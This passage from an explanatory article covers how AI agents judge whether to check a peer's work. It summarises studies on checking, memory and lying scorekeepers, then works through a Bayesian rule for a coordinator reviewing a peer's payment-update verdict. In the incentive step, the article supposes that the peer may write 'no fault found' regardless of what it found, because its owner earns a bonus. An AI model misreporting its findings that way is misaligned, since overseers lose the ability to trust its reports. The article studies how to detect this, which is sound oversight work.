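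These mistakes could come from misjudging how reliable a partner is, so Chu and Huang gave the models the correct probabilities in 24 of the scenarios. In decisions made with the same history, Luna corrected four mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six but made five new ones. Qwen went from 12 perfect scenarios to 20, but mostly because it gave fewer unusable answers. Knowing how reliable a peer is therefore doesn't guarantee a good decision about whether to check it. A program that calculates the expected cost of each action might help, but the benchmark did not test this.

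Each model played each scenario only once, and real agents rarely know all the probabilities and costs. Yujiao Chen's *Trust Between AI Agents*, which Chu and Huang cite, tested agents that had to work out a partner's reliability from experience. In Chen's game, four agents need a four-part password to escape from a room, and each knows one part. An agent can volunteer a complete password or pay a coin to check another agent's part. A wrong password kills the volunteer, but if nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three agents ran on the model being tested, and a script controlled the fourth.

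Chen compared agents that remembered earlier games with copies that did not. When the scripted partner was always right, memory reduced checking by roughly 60 to 85 per cent in the four more capable models. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3. The two smaller models changed much less, with Gemini 2.5 Flash going from 6.2 to 5.7.

Despite all this checking, Gemini 2.5 Flash's agents survived 44 per cent of the games in which the partner sometimes failed, compared with 84 per cent for GPT-5.1, which checked least. Nearly all of Gemini's losses happened because nobody volunteered a password. The exact results depend on the game's penalties, but any agent with a deadline can lose by checking for too long.

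Agents also reacted more strongly to failures that came close together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57 per cent of its checks at the scripted partner after two failures in a row, but only 24 per cent when the two failures were spread out. The two records would look the same in a simple count of successes and failures. The stronger reaction could still be sensible if a run of failures suggests that something has broken, but then the agent should check less once the problem has been fixed. The game used simple arithmetic puzzles and only five to ten runs per condition, so these patterns may not hold for harder work.

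An agent must also interpret a check correctly. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) gave models a history of rewards reported by a scorekeeper, who might have begun reporting the opposite of every result from a certain round onwards. The models also saw one round's true result. Under the rules, a lying scorekeeper would lie in every later round, so this single check showed whether the scorekeeper was lying.

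The larger models caught nearly every liar but often called honest scorekeepers liars too. Qwen2.5-72B did so 38 per cent of the time, even when nothing in the game had changed. These older models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, so current agents may do much better. If an agent does make this mistake, clean checks will build less trust than they should.

### From the prior to a decision

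A complete rule for the payment update combines these calculations with those from earlier sections. All the numbers below are invented.

Because 80 per cent of updates are sound, the coordinator starts with prior odds of 4 to 1 that this one is sound.

Engineers have planted 20 flawed and 20 sound updates among the peer's tasks. The peer found 15 of the flaws and passed 19 of the sound updates. From this record, the coordinator uses the beta method to estimate that the peer writes "no fault found" for 91 per cent of sound updates and 27 per cent of flawed ones. It then multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio and puts the chance of a flaw at 7 per cent.

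However, planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. The engineers also gave the peer ten old updates with real flaws that had escaped earlier tests, and it missed five. If the coordinator uses this miss rate instead, the estimated chance of a flaw rises to 12 per cent.

A second peer also reported "no fault found", but it runs on the same base model and had read the first peer's verdict, so the coordinator gives its report no extra weight. The same report from an independent, equally reliable peer would have lowered the chance of a flaw to 7 per cent.

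The coordinator then considers the peer's incentive. The peer gained nothing by approving the test updates, but its owner gets a bonus if this one goes out on time. The coordinator guesses that the peer had a 20 per cent chance of writing "no fault found" whatever it discovered, which raises the estimated chance of a flaw to 14 per cent. If the same bonus had applied during the tests, the peer's record would already reflect any such bias, and the coordinator should not count it again.

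Finally, the coordinator considers the stakes. Waiting until morning would lose 10 points. Having an agent on a different base model spend the remaining twenty minutes reviewing the code that moves money would lose 1 point. Suppose this review would catch half of any flaws the peer missed and never raise a false alarm. The table shows the expected loss from each choice, depending on how much damage a flaw would do.

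| Loss if a flaw is released | Release now | Check, then release if clean | Wait until morning | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 10 | Rely on the report |
| 100 | 13.9 | 8.7 | 10 | Check |
| 200 | 27.8 | 15.6 | 10 | Decline to release |

If a flaw would mean losing 200 points, the quick check isn't worth buying, because the coordinator would wait whatever the result. Even after a clean result, there would be a 7 per cent chance of a flaw and an expected loss of 15 points.

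Some steps in this rule have much better support than others.

| Step | What supports it | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Probability theory | Treating this update as typical of past ones |
| Record | Probability theory, and experiments in which short tests predicted accuracy on similar questions | Using old flaws to predict how often the peer will miss new ones |
| Shared origin | Many studies of correlated errors | Giving the second report no weight, since discounting copies sometimes made answers worse |
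| Incentive | Economic theory, simulated markets and training experiments with small models | The 20 per cent guess |
| Stakes | Decision theory, and a benchmark in which one model applied it almost perfectly | Estimating the losses and the quality of the quick check |

Nobody has tested the complete rule on a group of AI agents. In this example, the decision depends heavily on how well the peer finds real flaws. If the coordinator had used only the planted flaws and ignored the bonus, it would have put the chance of a flaw at 7 per cent. With 200 points at stake, it would then have run the quick check and released the update if the check found no flaw, instead of waiting. So the engineers would learn more by testing the peer on more old flaws than by planting more easy ones.
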